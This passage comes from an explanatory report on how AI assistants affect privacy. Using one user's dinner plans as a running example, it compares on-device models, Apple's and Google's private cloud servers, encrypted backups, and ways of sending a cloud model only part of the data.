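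Outsiders can at least run such tests on a device. Hagenah could examine Recall because it runs on computers that people own, and he published his findings although Microsoft disagreed with him. When an ordinary cloud provider changes how its servers handle requests, outsiders have no copy of the software to examine.

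## When the apps already keep the data on their own servers

Ana's email provider has her pharmacy receipt and her calendar provider has her clinic visits, and both had them before she used an assistant. Running the model on her phone doesn't delete their copies, so how much it protects her depends partly on what these companies can already read.

### Syncing, backup and encryption

Syncing keeps the same records on several devices, usually through a server. An appointment Ana adds on her phone appears on her laptop, and one she deletes disappears from both. A backup is a copy of an app's or device's data at one moment, which she can restore if she loses the phone. It can contain data that the app has since removed. If WhatsApp makes a backup before a disappearing message expires, the message stays in that backup until the next one, as EFF explained in a 2025 guide.

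Companies often describe this data as "encrypted", which can mean several things. Encryption in transit protects data on its way between a device and a server, which then decrypts it. Encryption at rest scrambles stored data with a key. A thief who steals the disk without the key can't read the data, but the host usually has the key, so it can still read the data, index it or hand it to a court. With end-to-end encryption, only the users' devices have the key, so the host can't read the data it stores.

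The table shows which companies can read the content of one person's account. Advanced Data Protection is an optional iCloud setting that extends end-to-end encryption to more of an Apple user's data.

| Service and setting | Who holds a usable key | Companies that can read the content |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail and Google Calendar | Google | Google |
| Outlook mail | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| iCloud Mail and Calendars, even with Advanced Data Protection | Apple | Apple |
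| iMessage with standard protection and iCloud Backup on | The user's devices, and Apple through the backup | Apple |
| iMessage with Advanced Data Protection | The user's devices | None |
| WhatsApp chats | The users' devices | None |
| WhatsApp backups in iCloud or Google Drive, by default | Apple or Google | Apple or Google |
| WhatsApp backups with end-to-end encryption on | The user | None |
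| Signal chats and Secure Backups | The users | None |

Mail and calendars have the weakest protection, partly for technical reasons. According to Apple's *iCloud data security overview*, iCloud Mail has to work with the global email system, and calendars use a standard with no built-in support for end-to-end encryption. Google encrypts stored Gmail and Calendar data with keys it holds, according to a report by the journalist Dan Goodin cited in *Google adds client-side encryption to Gmail and Calendar. Should you care?* (Dissent, 2023). Microsoft says its service encryption for business mailboxes "isn't designed to block Microsoft personnel from accessing your data". Internxt's *Is Outlook Secure and Should You Use It for Private Emails?* makes the same point about Outlook generally. Internxt sells a rival storage service, but its claim fits how ordinary email works.

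Some organizations can prevent Google from reading the body of an email by using client-side encryption. The sender's browser encrypts the email before Google receives it, using keys that the organization controls. According to Google's *Learn about Gmail Client-side encryption*, the feature is available only on certain workplace and education plans, and the subject line, time and recipients remain readable. The page also lists "Google AI products" among the features that stop working when the encryption is on. Google's cloud assistant therefore can't summarize an encrypted email, but a model on the recipient's computer could do so after the computer had decrypted it.

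The entries for iMessage depend on the user's iCloud backup settings. Apple encrypts synced messages end to end by default. But if iCloud Backup is also on, the backup contains a copy of the key to those messages, and under standard protection Apple can open the backup. Advanced Data Protection prevents this by encrypting the backup end to end as well. If the user turns off iCloud Backup, the phone creates a new key to protect future messages, and Apple does not store that key.

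WhatsApp can't read the backups that its users keep with Apple or Google, but those two companies can, as EFF has pointed out. Users can prevent this by turning on end-to-end encryption for the backup, with a password or a 64-digit key. In October 2025, WhatsApp (2025) announced that a fingerprint, face scan or screen lock would also work. According to Tom's Guide's *WhatsApp now offers 'end-to-end' encrypted backups*, a backup of the whole phone may still include a copy of the chats without end-to-end encryption, unless the user excludes WhatsApp from it.

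Encrypted backup is slowly becoming the default. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp introduces cloud backup storage on Android and iOS* (2026) describes a test version that lets users store backups with WhatsApp itself, where end-to-end encryption is mandatory. Sharma (2026), in *WhatsApp is finally giving Android users a way to back up chats*, expects more Android users to get this option within weeks. Signal's backups are optional, and Signal never receives the 64-character key that decrypts them.

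"None" in the table refers only to content. A chat company can still record who wrote to whom and when. Each entry also covers only one person's account, while a group chat leaves a copy on every member's phone. Suppose that each of the *n* other members has a chance *p* of keeping a backup that some company can read, and that they choose their settings independently. The chance that at least one of them does is

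$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is one half, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance is 75% for Ana's two friends and over 99% for a group with eight other members. Even if Ana fully protects her own backup, her message about wine may still be in a friend's Google account.

### The UK's demand for access to iCloud

British users who had not already turned on Apple's Advanced Data Protection can no longer do so. In early 2025, the Washington Post reported that Britain's Home Secretary had served Apple with a technical capability notice, requiring it to be able to provide access to the data this setting protects worldwide. The legal scholars Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that such a notice does not itself authorize surveillance. It obliges a company to remain able to help when the authorities have a warrant, which can include being able to remove encryption the company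 applied.

Apple responded by withdrawing the setting from new British users, so ten categories of their data, including backups, photos and notes, have only standard protection. Apple emphasized that iMessage remains end-to-end encrypted in Britain. This protects messages in transit, but if a British user has iCloud Backup on, Apple has a way to read the stored messages.

In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Britain issued another order within weeks, according to the Financial Times. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new demand as limited to UK users. Apple's first legal challenge ended because of a "change of circumstances", and the company brought a second in July 2026.

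The government refused throughout to confirm that any notice existed, but on November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple one. The tribunal has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful and expects the main hearing in the first half of 2027 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). In *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), a government spokesperson compared the power to issue such notices to a judge's authority to let police search a home or a parcel. Apple says it has never built a back door and never will.

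The outcome will affect what Apple can read whether or not British users run their assistants locally. Running a model on the phone can keep a new company from receiving a message, but it doesn't remove a key that the phone has already uploaded.

### The argument that local processing gains little

Someone whose mail company already has the receipt may wonder what a local model is for. The argument runs as follows:

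1. The host already has the data.
2. A second reading by the same company tells it nothing new.
3. Therefore, keeping the model on the device protects nothing.

The argument is strongest for someone like Dev, who uses Gmail and Google Calendar, backs up WhatsApp to Google Drive without end-to-end encryption, and asks Gemini to plan his dinners. Google can already read his receipts, appointments and chats. If he switched to a local model, Google would still have all of them, and so would anyone who broke into his account.

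Ana's case is different because more than one company hosts her data. Her mail company and her calendar company have one clue each, and the company that runs a cloud assistant may have none. No single company necessarily holds these records together, even though each is already on some company's servers. In the earlier calculation, combining them raised the estimate from at most 14% to 83%.

End-to-end encrypted chats also aren't stored in readable form on a company's servers unless someone has made a readable backup. Even then, the company storing the backup often isn't the one that runs the assistant. If Ana's friend keeps a readable copy in Google Drive, that is a poor reason to give a different company another copy under Ana's name.

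The second premise is more plausible. Mail companies run software over every message to filter spam and make the mailbox searchable. One more automatic reading adds very little privacy risk if the company keeps nothing from it, as Google promises for Gemini's summaries inside Gmail. But companies do keep data from many readings. For example, the summaries in Gemini's saved activity remain after the user deletes the email, and Google may train on them.

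A second reading can also produce a conclusion that the company could have drawn before but hadn't, which is a change of use in Datta's sense. Google has long been able to compare Dev's receipts with his appointments. When he asks for a restaurant, its software may make that comparison and save the conclusion as a sentence. An employee, a hacker or a court could later read that sentence instead of searching ten thousand emails for the clues.

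Dev could reasonably answer that he trusts Google with his entire mailbox, so he can trust it with a summary. If he also accepts that Google may change how it uses the summary, a local model gives him little extra privacy, and he might prefer a cloud model for its better answers. But his choice depends on one company already hosting all his data, so it is not a general argument against local models.

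### Counting what changes for Ana

Counting what each design adds makes the difference between Ana and Dev clearer. A record is newly readable if a company can read it and could not before. A new combination is a set of two or more records that one company can now read together but could not before. A new use is one record that a company uses for a new purpose.

There are 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 ways to choose at least two records from *n*. If a company could read *m* of them before and can read all *n* afterwards, the number of new combinations is

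$$(2^n-n-1)-(2^m-m-1)$$

For Ana's three clues, this gives four new combinations if the company had none or one of them, three if it had two, and none if it had all three. The table shows only what companies gain, and its last column uses the same illustrative likelihood ratios as before.

| Design | Newly readable records | New combinations | New uses | Estimated chance that Ana is pregnant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
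| Her mail company runs the assistant | 2: the visits and the message | 4 | 3 | Mail company: from 11% to 83% |
| A fourth company runs it | 3: all the clues | 4 | 3 | Fourth company: from 2% to 83% |
| Her phone runs it | 0 | 0 | 0 | No change |
| Her phone runs it and writes "no alcohol for Ana" in her synced calendar | 1: the note | 1: the note with the visits | 1: storing and syncing the note | Calendar company: from 14% to 45% |

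In the first design, the mail company would receive Ana's calendar through a connector and her chat through her phone. It would gain two records it couldn't read before, while a newcomer would gain three. Either company could then combine all three records, so both end up at 83%. Choosing the newcomer also adds one more company that hackers could break into or a court could order to produce her data, so her mail company is still the slightly better choice if their terms are equally good.

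Gemini allows up to three new uses of Dev's data, which a local model would prevent. It doesn't let Google read any more of Dev's records or combine them in new ways.

The counts are crude because most combinations of records reveal nothing, and a single email about a diagnosis can matter more than a hundred restaurant receipts. The counts also leave out what the app hosts might learn from the assistant's searches. If a cloud assistant searches Ana's mail through a connector, her mail company may receive search terms such as "pregnancy" that she never searched for herself. If her phone searches its own copy of her mail instead, it doesn't send those terms to the company.

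### When a local assistant writes to a synced calendar

The last row of the table involves a transfer of data to a company that is easy to miss. Suppose Ana plans the dinner with the internet off. The assistant chooses the trattoria and adds an entry to her calendar: "Friday 7.30, dinner with Ben. No alcohol for Ana." When she reconnects, her phone syncs the calendar as usual, and the calendar company receives the entry.

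The calendar company already had the clinic visits, which have a likelihood ratio of 8. From the note, it now also gets the clue from the chat, which has a ratio of 5. The odds rise from 8:49 to 40:49, and the probability from 14% to 45%. The model and the original message have stayed on the phone, but the company has learned what an end-to-end encrypted message contained.

The entry could easily have revealed more. If the assistant had written "Ana is probably pregnant", the calendar company would have had the conclusion the phone drew from all three clues, without needing to infer it. If it had written "Not Thursday, Ben has therapy", the company would have learned about Ben's therapy. Anyone who shares Ana's calendar could also read these notes, and if she sent Ben a calendar invitation, his calendar company might get a copy too.

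Permissions don't normally prevent this. Chung and Badhe note that permission to use a calendar may not limit whether an assistant combines an event with email, stores a fact it infers, or later puts that fact in a message. If Ana wants the assistant to book things, she has to let it write to her calendar, and the same permission covers an event's title, notes and guest list.

One remedy is to compare who can read the sources with who can read the destination. Let *R*(*x*) be the set of companies that can read *x*. A strict rule would let the assistant write to a destination *d* only if every company that can read *d* can also read each source *s* that influenced the text:

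$$R(d)\subseteq R(s)\quad\text{for every source } s$$

No company can read Ana's encrypted chat, so *R*(*s*) is empty for her message about wine, and the rule forbids copying the message into the calendar. The rule also forbids writing "trattoria" there, because the assistant chose the restaurant partly from receipts that the calendar company can't read. A useful assistant would need an exception for the time, the place and the guests, and would have to show Ana anything else before saving it. The restaurant's name would still reveal a little about her tastes, but no more than if she had typed it herself.

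How much Apple can read also depends on the app. Under Apple's standard protection, Apple holds the keys to synced notes, reminders and voice memos, while health and journal data are end-to-end encrypted. A local assistant that saves "no alcohol" as health data therefore reveals less to Apple than one that saves it as a reminder. Few users would know this, so the software should choose the safer place for them. Saving the note only on the phone would keep it off Apple's servers, but Ana would lose it if she lost the phone and hadn't backed it up.

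### Assistants that read encrypted chats

The examples so far assume that an assistant can access Ana's chats. Before Apple released Siri AI, EFF investigated how an assistant might do so in WhatsApp and Signal, and found that writing a message and receiving one carry different risks.

When someone uses an assistant to write a message, the assistant's company usually gets at least a temporary copy. On Android, users can connect WhatsApp to Gemini and ask Gemini to text a friend, and Google then receives the text Gemini composes. Outside researchers confirmed that dictating a WhatsApp message through Siri on an iPhone sent the text and identifiers such as the recipient's phone number to Apple's servers. Apple replied that this was expected behaviour for apps that use its Siri tools. Apple received the text before WhatsApp encrypted it, though the encryption still protected the message on its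 way to the recipient.

The privacy risk is harder to assess when Gemini reads incoming messages. By default, Gemini could not read notifications or the text inside secure messaging apps. Users could grant it access to notifications through a feature called Utilities, which can read, summarize and reply to them, including those from WhatsApp and Signal. EFF found no documentation of what Google collects or stores when Gemini uses this feature. When asked, Google said only that it protects user data and uses it responsibly. EFF concluded that no technical barrier prevented Google from reading these notifications, but this is not evidence that it does.

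Apple was clearer, stating that on-device models summarize notifications and that Siri can read unread messages aloud without sending their content to Apple. These statements don't cover a more complicated request such as Ana's dinner.

People who want to keep assistants out of their chats have several controls, though they are scattered across different menus:

| Phone | Control | What it does |
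|---|---|---|
| Android | Disconnect the app in Gemini's "Apps" menu | Stops Gemini from using that app |
| Android | Revoke the Google app's access to notifications | Stops Gemini from reading messages as they arrive |
| Android | Delete the Gemini app, where the phone allows it | Removes Gemini and returns the user to Google Assistant |
| iPhone | Turn off "Use with Siri Requests" for the app | Stops Siri from composing and sending messages through it |
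| iPhone | Turn off Apple Intelligence | Stops all of its features, including summaries made on the device |

EFF described these menus before the latest system updates, so some may have moved or changed. Turning off Gemini's activity history is also useful, but Google still receives each request and just keeps it for less time. iPhone users can turn off notification summaries for a single app, but the main Apple Intelligence switch turns all of its features on or off together.

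EFF asked phone makers for a separate AI permission for each app, like the existing one for location, and for a mode that processes data only on the device, which Samsung already offers. An on-device mode would let Ana's assistant read her chats without giving a company a copy, but she would need the per-app permission to keep the assistant out of one chat altogether.

On November 20, 2026, Signal announced that it would restrict the assistants built into iOS 27, and those on Android versions where it can detect an assistant trying to read its screen (Whittaker, 2026, *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*). The method resembles the screenshot blocking that Signal already used against Microsoft's Recall. Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind Signal, called the new assistants "an existential threat" to the app, because Signal can't control what happens to a conversation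 once the operating system has captured it.

The block is on by default, and Klosowski (2026) welcomed it as a useful barrier in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*. However, *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that it also prevents users from taking ordinary screenshots unless they turn it off in the settings. If Ben turns it off, his assistant may be able to read what Ana wrote to him. People who have let an assistant read their notifications should also hide message text there, because the assistant can read it without access to the screen.

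Signal's block applies to both local and cloud models. This is sensible because the app can't check where captured text will go, but it also stops a local assistant that would never have sent the text anywhere. If Ana's group used Signal, she would probably have to tell her assistant that she wasn't drinking. That is a minor inconvenience for one dinner, but the block would be a bigger problem for someone who can't easily read a screen and relies on an assistant to go through their messages.

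WhatsApp works with both Gemini and Siri, while Signal offers no Gemini connection. So people who choose an encrypted app because no company can read their chats also need to know which assistants can connect to it.

### Much, little or nothing

A local model makes the most difference for people whose records are spread across several companies, or whose important conversations are end-to-end encrypted. Ana is in both groups. Her phone can combine the three clues without giving any company a clue it didn't already have, as long as the assistant doesn't write the result into an app that syncs it.

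On-device processing changes little for Dev, because Google alone hosts his data and can already read everything the assistant needs. He avoids new summaries, inferences and uses of that data, which has some value if he distrusts Google's future terms. He could move to the other group by changing a setting. If he encrypted his WhatsApp backup end to end and deleted the old one, a cloud assistant that read his chats would give Google data it no longer had.

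A local assistant doesn't change what the hosts already store. If Ana worries that police will ask her mail company for the pharmacy receipt, or that someone will break into the company's servers, a local assistant won't help her. She would have to delete the receipt, ask the pharmacy to stop emailing her, or move to a mail service that can't read what it stores.

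## Cloud servers built so that the operator cannot read requests

When Ana's phone falls back to an ordinary cloud service, she depends on the provider's terms. With private cloud processing, she depends on them less, because the hardware and software are designed to stop the provider from reading her request while its servers answer it.

### Promises and barriers

A provider can promise to delete requests after 30 days, or to keep no record of them at all ("zero data retention"). Under either promise, the request is readable in memory while the model processes it, as Kerner (2026) notes in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*. A Reddit user quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* describes a stricter standard, "zero operator access", under which no one at the company can see the data at any point.

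An honest provider can break its privacy promises by accident. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced Apple's system in 2024, gives several examples. A new version of a service might log more than the old one. A load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, might record thousands of them while engineers trace a fault. During an outage, an administrator might copy personal data while backing up a server. Outsiders generally cannot detect any of this.

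Ideally, the server would never decrypt the request. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data, and multi-party computation splits a calculation among several companies so that none sees the input. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review by the security firm NCC Group, judge both impractical for this purpose. These methods can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern language model takes millions to billions of times more computation. The server therefore has to work on readable text, and users have to trust whoever built its hardware.

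### From the phone to a checked server

Private cloud processing starts with hardware designed to keep the people who run a server from reading the requests it handles. Cloud companies usually run programs inside virtual machines, simulated computers that share one physical server, whose host system can normally read their memory. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the host system can't use, as SiliconANGLE (2025) explains for AMD's version, SEV-SNP. Apple's own servers instead use Apple chips with a Secure Enclave, the component that protects keys on an iPhone.

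Protected memory is little use if the program inside it copies every request to a log, so the server also measures its software. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from the program's code. Changing even one character of the code gives a completely different number, and nobody can feasibly write another program that matches the original one:

$$m = H(\text{software})$$

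The hardware then signs the measurement *m* together with the server's public key, *pk*. This signed report is an attestation, *A*. The signing key, *k*, stays inside the chip:

$$A = \text{Sign}_k(m,\ pk)$$

Ana's phone checks the signature and looks for *m* in a public log, *L*, of approved software. Apple can add releases to the log but can't remove one without detection. It also promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it, so that researchers can inspect it. A new version could therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders can examine it, although Apple could not later deny having approved it.

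If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the context, *c*, with the server's public key:

$$\text{send } \text{Enc}_{pk}(c)\ \text{ only if } A \text{ is valid and } m \in L$$

The load balancers between the phone and the server have no key, so they cannot read the requests they forward. The server decrypts the context, runs the model, returns the reply and deletes the data. Apple's servers also encrypt their disks with a random key that they discard at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

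If all of this works, Apple learns nothing from Ana's dinner request, and its estimate of how likely she is to be pregnant does not change. But attestation only identifies the software, so software with a serious flaw can pass every check if its maker approved it without noticing the flaw.

### Apple's five requirements

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute around five requirements.

| Requirement | What it rules out | How Apple implements it |
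|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | Using a request for anything except the answer, or keeping it afterwards | Servers delete the data after replying |
| Enforceable guarantees | Relying on equipment that could leak data without breaking any technical rule | Load balancers and other outside machines never receive the keys |
| No privileged runtime access | An engineer opening requests during an outage, or loading extra software onto a running server | Servers have no remote login and no general logging tool |
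| Non-targetability | Steering one person's requests to a server that an attacker controls | Requests carry no identity, and each one works on only a few servers |
| Verifiable transparency | Showing researchers one program and running another | Phones send data only to servers whose measurements are in the public log |

Non-targetability means that an attacker who has taken over one server can't direct Ana's requests to it. A relay run by another company hides her phone's internet address from Apple, and a single-use credential shows that the phone may use the service without showing whose phone it is. The load balancer therefore can't identify her when it offers the phone a small group of servers.

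Her requests could still reach that server by chance. Suppose that Apple has *N* servers, that a phone encrypts each request for *s* of them chosen at random, and that an attacker controls one. The chance that the attacker's server could decrypt at least one of *r* requests is

$$P = 1-\left(1-\frac{s}{N}\right)^r$$

If there were, for illustration, 10,000 servers and groups of 20, the chance would be 0.2% for one request, 18% for 100 and 86% for 1,000. A break-in that lasts long enough could therefore well expose something a frequent user sent. The attacker would not know in advance whose request it was, but a context that mentions dinner with Ben and an appointment at a named clinic might identify the user.

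### Apple's servers in Google's data centres

Until June 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's chips in data centres that Apple controlled. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* then announced that the most demanding requests, which could include the one about Ana's dinner, would run on Google Cloud. Apple is also keeping its own servers.

The new servers combine parts from three other companies. Intel's processors isolate virtual machines with a technology called TDX, and NVIDIA's graphics chips run the model. Google's Titan chip helps verify that a machine starts up with the right software. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the combination protects data along the whole path between the processor and the graphics chip. Google and Apple also developed an open-source version of the host software so that outsiders can inspect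 it.

Apple added several protections because it does not own these machines. Its devices accept only software that Apple has cryptographically approved, so Google can't substitute its own. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the system, which makes it harder for someone to add a tampered server unnoticed.

Apple also requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any part that could leak user data if someone compromised it. A root of trust is a component that the other security checks depend on, such as a chip that signs attestations. With two, an attacker who could forge Intel's signature would still need to defeat another company's check.

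According to MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026), users can agree once or always when iWork and Freeform ask to send data to Google Cloud, and Google is not allowed to train on the data or keep it long-term. That ban is an ordinary promise that would matter if the technical barrier failed.

In June, Apple wrote that the Google Cloud servers would gradually gain the full set of protections over the summer. It also promised an updated security guide and details of a research programme later in the year. As of early December 2026, Apple appears not to have announced that the protections are complete or published the updated guide. Siri AI has been rolling out since September, so some users' requests may already be processed under protections that outsiders can't fully check.

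Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asks what would happen if a government demanded something of Google that it could not demand of Apple. If the design works, Google could hand over only encrypted text. To get more, Google would have to attack the hardware, because it can't approve new software.

An order to Apple would be more dangerous, because Apple can approve new versions of the server software. A government could in principle order it to approve a version that copies requests. The order might be secret, as Britain's demand for access to iCloud data was. Apple would have to enter that version in the public log before any phone would use it. Researchers could then catch it, but only after Apple published the software, and only if they recognized the change.

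### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes much the same steps as Apple's system. AMD processors with encrypted memory receive and direct the requests, and Google's chips, called TPUs, run the model. Relays operated by other companies hide the phone's internet address. The servers discard a user's data when the session ends.

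Google's *Private AI Compute* names two early uses on Pixel phones, Magic Cue and summaries in the Recorder app. The ordinary Gemini app evidently works differently, because Google can show Gemini chats to human reviewers and keep them for 18 months. It could do neither if only servers of this kind could read the chats.

In the version that Anderson and colleagues reviewed, users had to trust Google more than iPhone users have to trust Apple. The phone encrypted the request with a public key built into Google's software, and an internal Google system called Borg Prime controlled which servers could have data decrypted with the matching private key. Google published hashes of its server programs, but outsiders could not yet inspect the attestations.

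Anderson and colleagues conclude that this gives strong protection against a rogue employee, because Google manages the critical parts under separate procedures and no single insider could compromise them. Google as a whole could still expose data by having Borg Prime authorize an altered server. They consider some power of this kind unavoidable, since Google also designs the chips that read the data. They know of no commercially reasonable protection that Google left out.

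Google has since made the system easier to check. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company has published a tamper-proof record of its server software, and that phones will be able to verify the software before sending personal data.

Meta's Private Processing, which offers summaries of WhatsApp messages, has similar aims. WhatsApp's encryption otherwise keeps readable messages off company servers, but if Ben asks for a summary of the group chat, Ana's message about wine has to enter the memory of a Meta server. The message's secrecy then depends on that server's hardware as well as on the chat's encryption.

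### When a private server starts to remember

A server that keeps no user data between requests can't give an assistant memory. On September 23, 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* announced a plan to store each user's context in a separate encrypted database, with the keys held only on the user's devices. When the user asks something, the device connects to a protected server over an encrypted channel. The server briefly decrypts the data in isolated memory, answers, saves anything new and encrypts the database again. Pogorelec notes that Google presents uses such as moving a task from smart glasses to a laptop as possibilities, not current features.

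Because the keys stay on the device, a thief who copied the database would get only encrypted text, as would a court that ordered Google to hand it over. Storing the data still changes the risk in several ways.

A break-in could expose much more if the assistant keeps a memory of past requests. Suppose Ana makes one request a day for three years, and an intruder then controls the server that handles them for one day. The intruder gets only that day's request if the server keeps nothing, but may get what the assistant saved from about 1,100 requests if the server decrypts her whole memory to answer her. The server could limit the damage by decrypting only the entries it needs, but it would have to find those entries without opening the rest.

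Ana would also have to trust future versions of the software. With a stateless service, an update can affect only the requests she makes after it. If the service keeps a memory, an updated version can also read what she shared before the update, once her phone unlocks the database. The phone's check of the server matters more in that case, because it protects her past requests as well as her current one.

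The encrypted database can also continue to exist after Ana chooses to delete it. A court could order Google to preserve a copy, as one ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats, and then demand Ana's phone to decrypt it. If her devices destroyed every copy of the key, the preserved database would be unreadable. But if the key were stored only on her devices and she lost them all, she would lose the memory too. Google could offer a way to recover the key, but any recovery method creates another place where someone might obtain it.

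### What outsiders have checked

Apple and Google both cite independent examinations, but these involved very different work. Apple commissioned a SOC 3 examination, a standard type of review of a company's controls. Apple says it covered the Private Cloud Compute "Provisioning System", the process that prepares servers for use. In this process, Apple takes high-resolution images of a server's components, seals the server, checks it again at the data centre and issues the certificate that phones check for. A good result is evidence that the servers are genuine, but not that the software running on them keeps requests private.

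NCC Group examined the design of Private AI Compute in more depth. Google paid for 100 person-days of work between spring and autumn 2025, including 15 on the public summary. The consultants reviewed the overall architecture and then selected parts in detail, including the relay, the encryption and the log of software. They did not examine AMD's confidential computing platform or the phone apps that use the service, so they would not have detected an app that sent its data elsewhere before contacting the protected server.

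The most notable privacy finding by Anderson and colleagues concerned the relay. An attacker who studied the timing of traffic might, in some conditions, work out who had sent a request. They rated this hard to exploit, and Google replied that the traffic of many simultaneous users makes it difficult to match requests to senders. The other main findings included ways to overload parts of the system, which would interrupt the service without exposing data. Trail of Bits, another security firm, lists an audit from September 2026 for the planned memory layer.

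Outsiders can also look for flaws without being invited to a particular project. Apple paid $150,000 to Drinor Selmanaj, the founder of the security company Sentry, for finding a flaw that undermined the privacy guarantees of its servers, according to *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026). He found it with research tools that Apple provides for simulating one of its servers, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026).

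The discovery supports Apple's decision to publish its software, because few outsiders could have found such a flaw in an ordinary cloud service. It also shows that software in the public log can be unsafe. Until someone found the flaw, a server with it would have passed a phone's checks.

### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, academics published TEE.fail, an attack on confidential computing that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe the data passing between a server's processor and its memory chips. They recovered keys that sign attestations on Intel and AMD machines. Someone with such a key can pass off an unprotected server as a protected one, and the researchers showed that this also undermines the guarantees of NVIDIA's graphics chips. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

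This attack requires opening a server and installing equipment, which most hackers can't do but a data centre's owner, technicians or suppliers could. An attacker could also buy a machine, extract its key and use the key to pass off a server elsewhere as a protected one. Apple's hardware ledger should help against that, because the attacker's machine would not be listed.

Other attacks need no physical access. In January 2026, researchers in Germany published StackWarp, an attack that lets someone who controls the host system interfere with a supposedly protected virtual machine on AMD processors. AMD issued a fix. Side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing or power use, often need the same control of the host. SiliconANGLE notes that AMD's technology includes some defences against side-channel attacks.

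Apple accepts that confidential computing may not be enough against someone who controls the host. On Google Cloud, it therefore applies its rules on publication and administrator access to both the host's software and the virtual machine that handles the request. This makes software attacks by an insider harder, but physical attacks remain a concern, particularly from Google itself. If Titan is one of the two roots of trust for a component, Google makes that root and has physical access to the other. In that case, the arrangement protects Ana better against a single Google technician than against Google as a company.

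There is no public evidence that Apple or Google has used such an attack to read users' requests, and both would have a lot to lose by doing so. But private cloud processing is meant to make users less dependent on a company's good behaviour, so it is fair to ask what each could do if it tried.

### How close it comes to a phone

The table compares private cloud processing with running the model on Ana's iPhone. It assumes that the private cloud keeps no memory.

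| Party | Model on her phone | Private cloud processing |
|---|---|---|
| An employee of the provider, acting alone | Has no request to read | Faces a strong technical barrier |
| The provider as a whole | Would have to change the phone's software | Could approve altered software, with some risk of detection, or tamper with hardware it controls |
| The data centre's owner and the chip makers | Play no part in the request | Could help to defeat the barrier |
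| Hackers | Have to break into her phone | Could reach many people's requests through one flaw, but would struggle to pick hers |
| Courts and police | Need the phone | Find no past requests on the server, but could try to compel changes to the system |
| Her mail and calendar companies | Still have their own copies | Still have their own copies |
| A partner who knows her passcode | Can read what is on the phone | Can read what is on the phone |

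Private cloud processing protects an ordinary user almost as well as on-device processing against most of the risks they have reason to worry about. The provider has no chats to train on, show to reviewers or use for advertising, and a change in its terms can't apply to data it never kept. Ana also gets better answers from a large model than she would from a local one.

How much extra trust a private cloud requires depends on who makes the user's phone. An iPhone owner already relies on Apple, so sending a request to Apple's own servers requires fairly little extra trust. If the request goes to Google Cloud, the owner must also trust Google, Intel and NVIDIA, although Apple has tried to design the system so that none of them can defeat it alone. For a Pixel owner, Google makes both the phone and the private cloud, so the main additional company to trust is AMD.

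Some differences from on-device processing remain whichever phone Ana chooses. Apple itself points out that data held only on users' devices has no central point of attack. Attackers have far more reason to break into a server that handles requests from millions of people than into Ana's phone. She also has little control over when her phone sends a request to such a server. The report that an iPhone can export and a Pixel's network log both show private cloud requests only after they have been sent.

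For Ana's dinner, these differences probably matter less than whether the assistant picks a good restaurant. A journalist whose calendar could identify a source has more to fear from a government that can pressure Apple or Google, and would do better to keep the request on the phone and accept a weaker answer.

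## Sending the cloud model only part of the data

Before Ana's phone sends a request to any server, it can reduce what the request contains. Data minimization means sending no more personal data than the task needs. If *D*(*c*) measures how much a context *c* discloses and *Q*(*c*) the quality of the resulting answer, the phone should send

$$c^* = \arg\min_{c} D(c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(c)\ge q$$

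where *q* is the lowest quality Ana would accept.

*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a search for this minimum that tries versions of a prompt, starting with the one that discloses the least. On real-world prompts, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the personal details and needed only a vaguer version of another 8.6%. The smallest model tested needed 69.7% of them unchanged. A strong cloud model can therefore work with much less personal data than people usually give it. But the search tests prompts on the model that will answer them, while Ana's phone would have to predict what the model needs before sending anything.

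The phone can reduce disclosure in four main ways.

| Method | What the phone does | Example from Ana's dinner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing | Leaves out whole items | Drops the pharmacy receipt | The phone has to judge what is relevant |
| Masking | Replaces values with labelled placeholders | "Ben" becomes PERSON_1 | The text around the placeholder can still reveal a lot |
| Rewriting the task | Turns it into a different problem with the same structure | Three friends' free evenings become three machines' idle hours | It fails if the answer depends on the subject |
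| Adding noise | Replaces some values at random | "Friday" may become "Monday" | False details can spoil the answer |

Sending embeddings instead of text is not a safe fifth option, because attackers can often reconstruct short texts from them.

### Keeping the records on the phone

The most thorough way to remove personal data is to send the task without any personal records. *LSRP* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which the cloud model receives only the task and returns general guidelines, which a small local model combines with the user's data. To choose among four styles of guidance, the device finds synthetic users who resemble the real one and picks the style that worked best for them.

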